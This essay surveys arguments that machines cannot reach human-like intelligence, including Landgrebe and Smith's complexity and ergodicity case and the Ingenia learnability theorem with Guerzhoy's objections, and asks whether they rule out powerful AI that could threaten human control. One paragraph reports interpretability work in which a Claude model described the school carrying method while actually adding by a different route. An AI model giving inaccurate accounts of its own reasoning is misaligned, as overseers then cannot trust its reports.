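# Arguments that machines cannot have human-like intelligence, and whether they rule out powerful non-human intelligence

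## What the sceptics claim and what would follow from it

Whether a machine could have a mind like a human being's is an old question in philosophy and in the sciences of the mind. A number of researchers in cognitive science, linguistics and animal behaviour answer that artificial systems will never think as people do. Some of them go on to conclude that machines will therefore never become powerful enough to threaten human control of the world. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, for instance, hold that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible, and their subtitle promises "artificial intelligence without fear". Laid out in steps, the reasoning is:

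1. No machine will have human-like intelligence.
2. Great power over the world requires human-like intelligence.
3. So no machine will have great power over the world.

Human-like intelligence means intelligence that works by mechanisms similar to those of the human mind, or that shows the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever the mechanism.

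The inference is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. But nearly all the argument in the sceptical literature supports the claim that machines will not be human-like, and very little supports the claim that power requires being human-like. Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, provides a typical example in *Why AI won't take over the world* (2024), his review of the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He discusses the context of conversation, irony, empathy and the chemistry of the brain to show that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is out of reach. By AGI he means a system with every human intellectual ability and more. He gives no separate reason why a system without those abilities could not take over. He even calls military AI particularly dangerous because it lacks general intelligence and cannot adapt, though this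 is a danger of mistakes rather than of takeover.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology who has written at length on AI risk, objects to this gap in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument* (2022). He calls it an "implicit and unwarranted assumption" that AGI must come before any machine could seize control. The assumption could be true, but the human case doesn't establish it. Humans are the only species to have come to dominate the planet, and it is natural to suspect that something about human minds explains why. But this shows only one way of becoming powerful, and the assumption requires that there be no other.

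The modern debate goes back to 1972, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*. Dreyfus argued that people rely on bodily skill and a feel for what is relevant, neither of which anyone can write down as rules for a program. Programs still improved, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, while AlphaGo beat the best Go players between 2015 and 2017. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people change what counts as "real intelligence" after each such success. Later critics, including the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gary Marcus, focused on the limits of neural networks, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 brought the dispute a much larger audience. None of the impossibility arguments is as widely accepted as the proof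 that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *Will AI Succeed?* takes this as a reason to think that AI may well match human intelligence in the end. The reason is weak, because philosophers seldom agree, but the lack of agreement does mean that the question of impossibility is still open.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

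Sceptics defend at least four different claims. From the mildest to the boldest:

- Today's AI systems differ from people.
- One method of building AI, learning from text, cannot produce a human-like mind.
- No machine, however anyone builds it, can have a human-like mind.
- No machine can be powerful.

Hardly anyone disputes that today's AI systems differ from people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman skill in some areas with errors that few people would make. They think such a system could be highly intelligent in its own way.

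The complaint against learning from text is more contested. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne associate Marcus with one version, which holds that making language models larger will never enable them to plan, so AGI will require a new kind of architecture. They reply that this may matter for the next few decades but much less for the next few thousand years, since a limit on one method does not rule out others.

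Experiments on existing systems cannot establish the stronger claim that no machine could ever have human-like intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe their thesis as "modal and universal", meaning that it concerns what is possible and covers every machine. They concede that the flaws they find in AI benchmarks do not prove it, because those flaws belong to particular tests. The thesis therefore has to rest on theory. Bergström's (2025) review of Gärdenfors's book *Kan AI tänka?* ("Can AI think?") makes Gärdenfors seem less cautious than he is, but it also reports that he sees no decisive argument either way on whether AI could reach human general competence.

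The most sweeping claim is that scientific barriers will keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, which Cappelen and his co-authors call a "technical plateau". They count AI as extremely powerful if it could threaten humanity's survival, and they doubt that this requires superintelligence. Millions of systems at roughly human level might be enough if they controlled weapons and large parts of the economy.

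### Mechanism and performance

A claim about mechanism concerns how a system does something. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that researchers there traced some of the computation inside one of its Claude language models as it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once, one to estimate the rough size of the sum and the other to work out the last digit exactly. The only number in the nineties that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The claim that this model does not add the way schools teach is therefore true (as it perhaps is of many adults doing sums in their heads), even though the model's answer was right.

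A claim about performance is about what a system can do. Gärdenfors, for example, writes that AI systems cannot handle cases outside the domain of their training. A researcher can test this by giving a system cases from outside that domain and scoring the results, without knowing how the system works.

Whether a machine can do a task and whether it does the task as a human would are separate questions. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) warns against inferring a human mechanism from a human-looking result, using the example of a digital clock and a mechanical clock that tell the same time. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against the opposite mistake, treating any departure from the human way of doing a task as proof that the ability is not genuine, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism".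 In their example, a giant table of memorised sums would not make a system competent at addition, because the table is useless for any sum that is not in it. A general procedure for adding would make it competent, even if no person adds that way.

A mechanism unlike ours limits what a system can do if it fails on cases the system will meet, and sometimes it does. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes image classifiers that correctly label a photograph as an orange but label it a power drill after slight changes to the image. A difference in mechanism is not enough to show that a system cannot do much. A sceptic also has to find failures of this sort and show that they are both lasting and important.

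Landgrebe and Smith's thesis addresses both resemblance to the brain and behaviour in open-ended environments, so if it is sound, it would limit what machines can accomplish. Most of the other arguments address only how machines work, or report failures in particular systems.

### Three fields and their evidence

Cognitive science studies how minds take in, store and use information, drawing on psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and computer modelling. It is relevant here because a claim that machines are not human-like needs some account of what it means to be human-like. The field also has long experience of inferring hidden abilities from behaviour. For example, babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported than at an object resting on a surface, which suggests that they know something about falling, even though they drop their toys with no apparent thought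 for gravity. Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, wants comparisons between people and machines to allow for abilities that ordinary behaviour may not show. He also treats whether a machine processes information as humans do as a separate question from whether it is intelligent at all.

Linguistics studies the structure of language, including grammar, sound and meaning, and how children acquire it. Linguists have a stake in this debate because sceptics often treat language as the clearest mark of a human mind, and the leading AI systems learn from language. The debate also returns repeatedly to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the way it shows on a given occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the verb. A language model can also perform below its competence.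 Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank that tested models on pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than checking which one it rated as more probable, because the question itself interfered with the model's performance.

Ethology and comparative psychology both study animal behaviour, the first traditionally in natural conditions and the second in the laboratory. Animals matter here because they are the only non-human minds available to study. Careful tests sometimes confirm a deep difference between animal and human minds. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language, which he could use despite the shape of his throat, but he still failed to learn its grammar. In Lund University's *AI lacks common sense*, Gärdenfors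 argues that crows do things AI cannot, such as bending wire into tools and finding hidden food months later. But crows solve problems with a bird's brain, so they are awkward evidence for a sceptic who also claims that getting things done takes a human-like mind.

### How a language model is trained

Several of the sceptics' arguments are about just one of the stages in making a language model. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In the first stage, developers run it over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each point, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if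 that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then shifts the adjustable values slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this a vast number of times.

In further training, people compare the model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Millière and Rathkopf explain that developers usually also train what the industry calls reasoning models, first on selected examples of step-by-step reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, an automatic checker marks each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

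Landgrebe and Smith, writing in October 2026, still treat supervised learning, in which a system learns to match given answers, as the tool that produces all language models. This omits later stages of training, in which a model can be rewarded for a correct solution that nobody has ever written down. A proof that a system fitted to human text can at best reproduce the patterns in that text would establish a serious limit on next-word prediction, but it would not by itself apply to those later stages. A sceptic can reasonably answer that the later stages begin from a network already shaped by text, and that they work only where someone can build a checker, but these are new arguments and need their own evidence.

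### What counts as intelligence

*Defining Intelligence* notes that neither psychologists nor computer scientists have settled on a definition of intelligence. Much of the dispute depends on which definition a writer picks. Gärdenfors quotes two, one from the German psychologist William Stern and one from Häggström, who was defining AGI in particular. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives a third, from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also put it in mathematical form.

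| Definition | What it asks for | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Stern | Consciously adapting one's thinking to new problems and conditions of life | A system that copes only with the familiar, or that adapts without consciousness |
| Häggström, for AGI | All the abilities behind human intelligence, among them memory, logic, spatial visualisation, planning, creativity and social manipulation | A system that lacks any one of them |
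| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | A system that achieves little, or succeeds only in a few settings |

The word "consciously" in Stern's test would by itself exclude an unconscious machine, however well it adapted. Gärdenfors instead says that AI fails the test because it cannot go beyond the domain of its training. Evidence could overturn that claim, but it depends on what counts as a domain. A chess program's domain is clear enough, but it is hard to say where the domain ends for a network trained on a large share of everything people have written.

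Häggström's list suits the sceptics rather well, although he is not one of them. By that list, a machine could surpass every human scientist, engineer and strategist and still not be AGI because it was poor at picturing shapes. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores a similar list. It requires an AI to match or exceed the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and it gives ten abilities equal weight, so a system with full marks on nine and nothing on the tenth gets 90 per cent and falls short. "Common sense" is a similar standard. Häggström (2021) observes in *Häggström hävdar tio år!* that people tend to use the phrase for whatever humans still do better. If so, there will be examples of machines without common sense until AGI arrives, and those examples would not show how far off it is.

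Landgrebe and Smith use stricter definitions. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) makes mastery of human dialogue a necessary condition of AGI, so a machine that ran an economy but conversed badly would not qualify. In their 2026 paper, they define intelligence as the brain's capacity to respond adequately, "without any preparation", to processes whose past is not a reliable guide to their future. Taken literally, that excludes anything that has been trained. It would also exclude people, because evolution and years of schooling prepare them.

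The goal-based definition has the opposite bias. It ignores likeness to people, and evidence about mechanism matters only to the extent that it predicts failure. The idea predates Legg and Hutter. *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* quotes a 1976 passage in which the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon measure a system's intelligence by "its ability to achieve stated ends". On this definition, "intelligent" comes close to meaning "powerful", and whether power requires a human-like mind becomes a question of fact. A writer who sets a generous enough standard can even say that machines already meet it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* in which two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist conclude that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist.

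The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made the same kind of charge against people who warn about AI. They argued in 2021 that the usual case for existential risk from AI switches between two senses of intelligence. Its proponents mean general intelligence, the full human range and beyond, when they say that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. But they mean instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching whatever goal one has, when they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon suggest that a machine with the full human range could also reason about ethics and might decide against a destructive goal. Häggström answers that the case for risk needs only instrumental intelligence for both claims. If he is right, the case does not depend on a machine being human-like.

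## The claimed proof that human-like cognition cannot be learned from data

Ruling out every human-like machine, not just the ones that exist today, requires a theoretical argument. The most precise attempt is a mathematical proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They conclude that no feasible method can use data on human behaviour to train a machine to behave as people do. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who attempts the task under ideal conditions.

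The proof treats human thought as a form of computation, without relying on anything special about brains, so it allows that a program that behaves like a person could exist. Its conclusion is that nobody could find such a program from data in a realistic amount of time. If the proof is correct, it matters more than any list of failures in current models, because it covers every method of learning from human behaviour, including those not yet invented. Whether it would also limit a system that does not imitate people is a separate question.

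### How the proof works

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the work needed to solve it grows too fast as the problem gets bigger. Suppose one method needs n² steps for an input of n bits, and another needs 2ⁿ. For a 100-bit input, a computer that takes a billion steps a second would finish the first method in a hundred-thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a computer a thousand times faster could handle inputs only about ten bits longer with the second method. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

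Dr Ingenia's problem has the name AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s*, described in at most *n* bits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in that situation. Her task is to find a program, no longer than *K* bits, for an algorithm *A* that meets this condition:

Pr( *A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

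Here *A*(*s*) is what the algorithm does in situation *s*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in *s*. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, and Pr is the probability over situations drawn from *D*. The fraction is therefore the score of a machine that picks its behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which *A* must beat that score.

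Dr Ingenia's search doesn't have to succeed every time, either, only with probability δ(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) can be tiny, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With *n* at 1,000, for example, a margin of one in a million could be acceptable. Her data contain no errors or irrelevant detail, and she may use any learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable under these ideal conditions, the messier problem facing real engineers must be at least as hard.

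The claimed proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable uses a reduction, which is a way of turning a solution to one problem into a solution to another. For example, anyone who can sort a list of numbers can also find the middle one by looking halfway down the sorted list. So if finding the middle number were intractable, sorting would be too. In the same way, if a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would yield a fast solution to a problem already known to be intractable, then AI-by-Learning has no fast solution.

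The known hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. It is promised that one of two things is true, and must work out which: either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program of that length does meaningfully better than a coin toss. In the second case, each program's probability of being right is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1 (unrelated to δ(*n*) above). If δ is one half and *n* is 10,000, the extra term is less than one in 10^30. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart. His proof depends on an assumption that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick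 to solve, even with the help of random choices.

The proof then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its pairs to *M*, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour. There are only two behaviours, 0 and 1, so chance is one half.
3. Run *M* many times, and test every program it produces on fresh pairs.
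4. If the best program clearly beats one half, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, *M* will eventually produce a program that beats chance. Even if each run had only a 1 per cent probability of success, the probability that 500 runs would all fail is less than 1 per cent. If no short program beats chance, *M* cannot produce one. Either way, the answer is almost certainly right, so *M* would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such *M* can exist.

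Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like in casual use but not under strict testing. Its errors, they say, will not stay small, however much it improves. They apply the same argument to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because each also has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also think engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

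Some of these conclusions would not follow even if the theorem applied to people. The theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, so its standard does not apply to a single trained system tested on situations of limited size. Language models already do much better than chance, in the everyday sense, at producing what a person might say. They often answer questions sensibly, while a random string of a hundred letters is almost never a sensible answer. A defender of the theorem could reply that this success won't carry over to more complex situations. That may be right, but researchers would have to test it.

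### The objection that human behaviour has structure

The main objection comes from Guerzhoy (2024), who argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof has no bearing on human behaviour in particular. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published his objection in 2026.

He first shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can learn. If photographs replace situations and labels replace behaviours, every step of the proof still goes through, because the only property of *D* it uses is that a computer can sample from it efficiently. The proof would then imply that no machine could feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, but neural networks have learned to do this, beginning with a well-known system in 2012. It would also imply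 that no machine could feasibly learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a trivial task.

Guerzhoy traces the flaw to two different uses of the letter *D*. In the description of the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, *D* is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, so the pairs that *M* receives in step 2 above need not resemble human behaviour. A method that learned well from human behaviour but failed on those pairs would not produce the contradiction. The proof therefore shows that for every fast learner there is some distribution it cannot learn, a result computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. The conclusion about human-like AI requires a proof that no fast learner can learn the distribution of human behaviour in particular.

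For example, the satisfiability problem asks whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. It is intractable in general, but there is a fast method for lists in which each condition mentions no more than two variables. Knowing that the general problem is hard therefore doesn't show that a given list is hard. Human behaviour is also highly structured. People's sentences mostly follow a grammar, and their chess moves follow the rules of chess.

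Structure helps a learner by reducing the number of functions it has to consider. For yes/no questions about inputs of 20 bits, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, different inputs. Each can be answered yes or no, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions. A learner that treats all of these as equally likely can never generalise. Even after a million different examples, half of the functions that fit them answer yes to the next new input, and half answer no. Suppose instead that the right answer is always a copy of one of the 20 input bits, which leaves only 20 possible functions. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones, and after ten examples only the right one is left about 98 per cent of the time.

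Such an expectation is called an inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The 20-bit case is simpler than AI-by-Learning in one respect. In AI-by-Learning, the limit of *K* bits on the program's length already narrows the options, so a moderate number of examples would in principle single out a good program. The search for that program takes so long because even a limit of 1,000 bits leaves more than 10^300 programs to choose from. A good inductive bias also shortens this search by guiding the learner towards promising programs.

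Guerzhoy gives the example of the convolutional network, the design behind the 2012 success on ImageNet, whose inductive bias suits natural images particularly well. He accepts that nobody may ever find an inductive bias that suits human cognition. But van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program that behaves like a person exists. A "learner" that ignored its data and printed out that program would solve the problem for human behaviour instantly. Their own assumptions therefore imply that a fast solution exists for the human case, although it is uncertain whether anyone can find one.

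To close the gap, a better proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", so that someone could show that a hard problem occurs in human behaviour. The 2024 paper describes the human distribution only informally. A defender might point out that people with pen and paper can carry out many algorithms, including ones that scramble their input beyond recovery. Guerzhoy considers the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a secret random key. No learner can predict the encrypted message without the key, but he thinks that leaving the key out of the data makes the problem unnatural. Predicting encrypted messages would also be a strange test of human-likeness, since people can't predict each other's encrypted messages either.

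The objection also undermines the claim that the real task is at least as hard as the one in the theorem. Perfect data make Dr Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every distribution may make it much harder. Guerzhoy concludes only that nobody has proved human cognition unlearnable, and the ImageNet example strongly supports that conclusion. He does not claim to have shown that human cognition is learnable.

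Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. The proof admits only distributions a computer can sample efficiently, and van Rooij has suggested on social media that this matters. Guerzhoy answers that the restriction is far too weak to single out human behaviour. It still admits distributions full of ungrammatical strings, and ones in which each behaviour is a cryptographic hash of the situation, a scrambled code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to predict from examples.

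In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. The article still relies on the theorem, and its main text does not mention Guerzhoy. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They also make an argument that does not depend on the theorem. They argue that a model could predict what people do without explaining how they think, just as people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them.

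### Five kinds of impossibility argument

Reading the proof could settle the dispute over the theorem, but most sceptical arguments can't be checked so directly. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, tries to make these other arguments equally precise. He sorts them by the kind of barrier said to keep language models from using language at a human level.

| Barrier | What the sceptic claims | Example |
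|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No program could do it, however long it ran | The Gödel argument |
| Intractable | Some program could do it, but none could do it in a realistic time | The frame problem |
| Unlearnable | A fast program exists, but training cannot find it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
| Beyond the model's capacity | No setting of the network's adjustable values would do it | The comparison of language models to programs that only count which words follow which |
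| Category error | Using language is not computation at all | The view that text alone can never convey meaning |

Limits on capacity are sometimes provable, but the proofs apply to particular designs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a neural network with a single layer cannot represent certain simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can represent these functions.

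Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to be about something deeper. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that human-level intelligence needs an internal model of the world and that language models lack one. But mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so some network could presumably contain a model of the world. LeCun's argument then depends on the claim that training on text won't produce one. Guerzhoy also reads one of the arguments of the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as a claim about learnability, but he sorts Noam Chomsky's arguments into several categories.

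If he is right, many of these barriers are less permanent than they sound, because engineers can change the data, the training method and the inductive bias. But the approximation theorems guarantee only that a suitable network exists, and it might be too large to build. So a sceptic can still argue that networks of a practical size lack the capacity.

In the version of the frame problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous, people who learn something new have to work out which of their other beliefs it affects, and almost any belief might matter. A system that checked every combination of 300 beliefs would have to check 2^300 of them, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Guerzhoy treats this as an argument about intractability, but only as a claim that human-level language *may* be intractable, since Fodor does not claim that people always solve the problem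 exactly, and they often overlook things that matter. If rough guesses about relevance are good enough for people, they could be good enough for machines, and rough solutions to intractable problems can be excellent. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is intractable in general, yet by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible.

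The Gödel argument, which the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose made famous, is meant to establish an absolute limit on computers. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas and Penrose reason that a computer follows formal rules, so a human mathematician can see a truth that the computer cannot prove, and therefore the mathematician is not a computer. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim that human thought is uncomputable, or sometimes as an indirect category-error argument. The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. Nobody has shown that people can recognise the consistency of rules as complicated as those of their own minds. A recent restatement, *Minding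 the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, holds that computers cannot construct a proof of Kruskal's tree theorem, though they can check one in set theory. But a computer that can check proofs can also find any proof that exists, given enough time, by generating every possible string of symbols and checking each in turn. Modern systems are much quicker than this exhaustive search. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes how an internal OpenAI model and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos each disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

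Guerzhoy's more general argument against claims that human-level language is intractable or unlearnable is that physical processes on Earth have already produced beings who have it. If producing such beings is an intractable problem, then either natural processes solved it anyway, which would mean that P = NP (that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve), or something exponentially unlikely happened here. We can't quite rule out the unlikely event, because nobody would exist to wonder about it on planets where it didn't happen. But Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt the standard belief that P and NP differ.

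His own objection to the Ingenia theorem suggests a less drastic way out. P and NP can differ even if the particular problem that nature solved was never one of the hard cases. Practical experience fits this. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post that treats the mathematical question as still open, observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

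The existence of people is evidence mainly against the broader claim that producing a human-like mind is infeasible by any method. It is weaker evidence that such a mind can be learned from data. Evolution did not use recorded examples of human behaviour, and it had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms to work with. Children do learn from examples, but they start with brains that evolution has already shaped. Landgrebe and Smith reject a related argument from physics because they hold that minds are complex systems whose behaviour no computer model can capture.

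## Arguments from complexity, life and the body

One argument from physics holds that the brain is a physical system and that a powerful enough computer can simulate any physical system, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith reject this argument, although they are materialists and agree that the brain is physical. They object that the claim about simulation is an unproved conjecture, and that even if it is true, somebody would have to tell the computer what to simulate. For one brain, that would mean specifying the state of roughly 10^26 particles, together with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. They allow that a computer might be able to work out the behaviour of such a system if somebody had the right equations and starting conditions, but they claim that nobody will ever have them.

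They add that even an exact simulation of one brain could not forecast an open environment. This matters less than they suggest, because real engineers can't do so either, and a simulated engineer who handled new problems as well as the original would be just as capable.

The main argument in the first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), slightly condensed, is this:

1. AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
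2. The only way to engineer such an intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith kept this core argument in the 2025 second edition. They call a system complex when its parts change what they do, its boundary with the surroundings shifts, a supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. The weather and all living things are complex in this sense. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex, because each part keeps its role and a few equations describe the whole.

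Landgrebe and Smith say AGI is mathematically impossible, just as solving the halting problem is, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They write that overcoming this obstacle would take a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus. They think the same obstacle rules out a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

### Ergodicity and a losing bet

The formal case that nobody can model complex systems rests on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity *X*, if the average of *X* over one long history equals its average over all the histories that could have happened:

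lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the average of *X* over a single history of length *T*, as *T* grows without limit. The right side is the expected value, the average over every possible history. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls a die ten thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will ten thousand people who roll once each.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training makes a system's errors small on past data, but theory guarantees small errors on future data only if both come from the same distribution. They argue that human intelligence and its environment are not ergodic, so the future will always differ from the training data, and no sample of human behaviour will ever be adequate.

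A simple bet shows what is wrong with this. A player's wealth rises by 50 per cent if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40 per cent if it lands tails. As Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, work out, the expected gain is 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with equal numbers of each loses about 5 per cent a round. For players who start with $100 each:

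| Rounds | Average over all possible outcomes | Player with equal heads and tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 20 | $265 | $35 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that almost everyone who keeps playing ends up with next to nothing, while a few very lucky players become so rich that they pull up the average. Wealth in this game is therefore not ergodic. Yet a computer can model the game exactly, in one line of code, and can calculate the probability of any outcome, such as the chance of about 14 per cent that a player will be ahead after 100 rounds. Neither a computer nor a person can predict how the next coin will land.

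Whether a process is ergodic also depends on what one measures. Peters and Adamou show that in this bet, changes in the logarithm of wealth are ergodic. Each round adds either 0.41 or −0.51 to the logarithm, and the average change is about −0.05 whether one follows a single player for a long time or many players for one round.

A lack of ergodicity also doesn't mean that the future must differ from the training data. Suppose half the lamps from a factory are permanently on and half are permanently off. The process is not ergodic, because an observer could watch one lamp forever and learn nothing about the other kind. But a learner that had seen a few hundred lamps would learn the rule that each lamp stays as it was the day before, and this rule would work for every new lamp.

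Landgrebe and Smith discuss the same bet and reply that it does not generalise, because real complex systems lack recurrent patterns. Such a lack would be an obstacle, but a different one from non-ergodicity, and they would have to show that it exists in each case. Human conversation has many recurrent patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models capture some of them, such as those of syntax, which the models get mostly right. They are right that the guarantee is missing, but a system can work well without one.

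In his otherwise favourable review, Gärdenfors accepts that most natural systems are probably not ergodic but says that Landgrebe and Smith cannot prove it. He also suggests that an insect's behaviour might be fully describable even if the behaviour of its individual cells is not. Physics offers many similar examples. A hot-air balloonist needs to know the temperature of the air in the balloon but not the path of each molecule. Gärdenfors does not extend the idea to people, whose behaviour is more varied than an insect's. But if behaviour can be simpler to describe than the cells that produce it, the brain's complexity alone does not show that human behaviour cannot be described.

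### From "cannot be copied" to "cannot be equalled"

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, attacks the argument more directly in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that "cannot" may mean that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could ever exist. The argument works only with the second meaning, but he finds evidence only for the first. The proof about the halting problem shows that any program that solved it would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. They review existing methods, find them all inadequate, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out a breakthrough. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus either. He is right that this does not prove impossibility,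 but nobody can model a whole brain now, and that could stay true for a very long time.

Rapaport also objects to the premise that AGI would require an emulation of the brain. He uses "emulation" for getting the same results by the same steps, and "simulation" for getting them by any method. He argues that AGI would need at most a simulation, which need not match any particular person because human abilities vary widely. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to showing that no ladder can reach the moon while overlooking rockets.

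The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. Predicting exactly where one hurricane will come ashore is much harder than building a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Simon grants that the brain's complexity may be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to upload a copy of a particular mind. A builder of AGI has the easier task of making a new mind of a similar kind. Simon adds that neural networks are complex systems in some of the relevant ways. For instance, their training is not ergodic, because it often gets stuck in one region of the possible settings and never visits the rest.

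Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require a perfect copy. In Simon's paraphrase, an "adequate" model is one whose predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. But Rapaport quotes them as wanting self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard no human driver meets. If "accurate enough" is the standard, researchers can test which tasks an approximate model can do.

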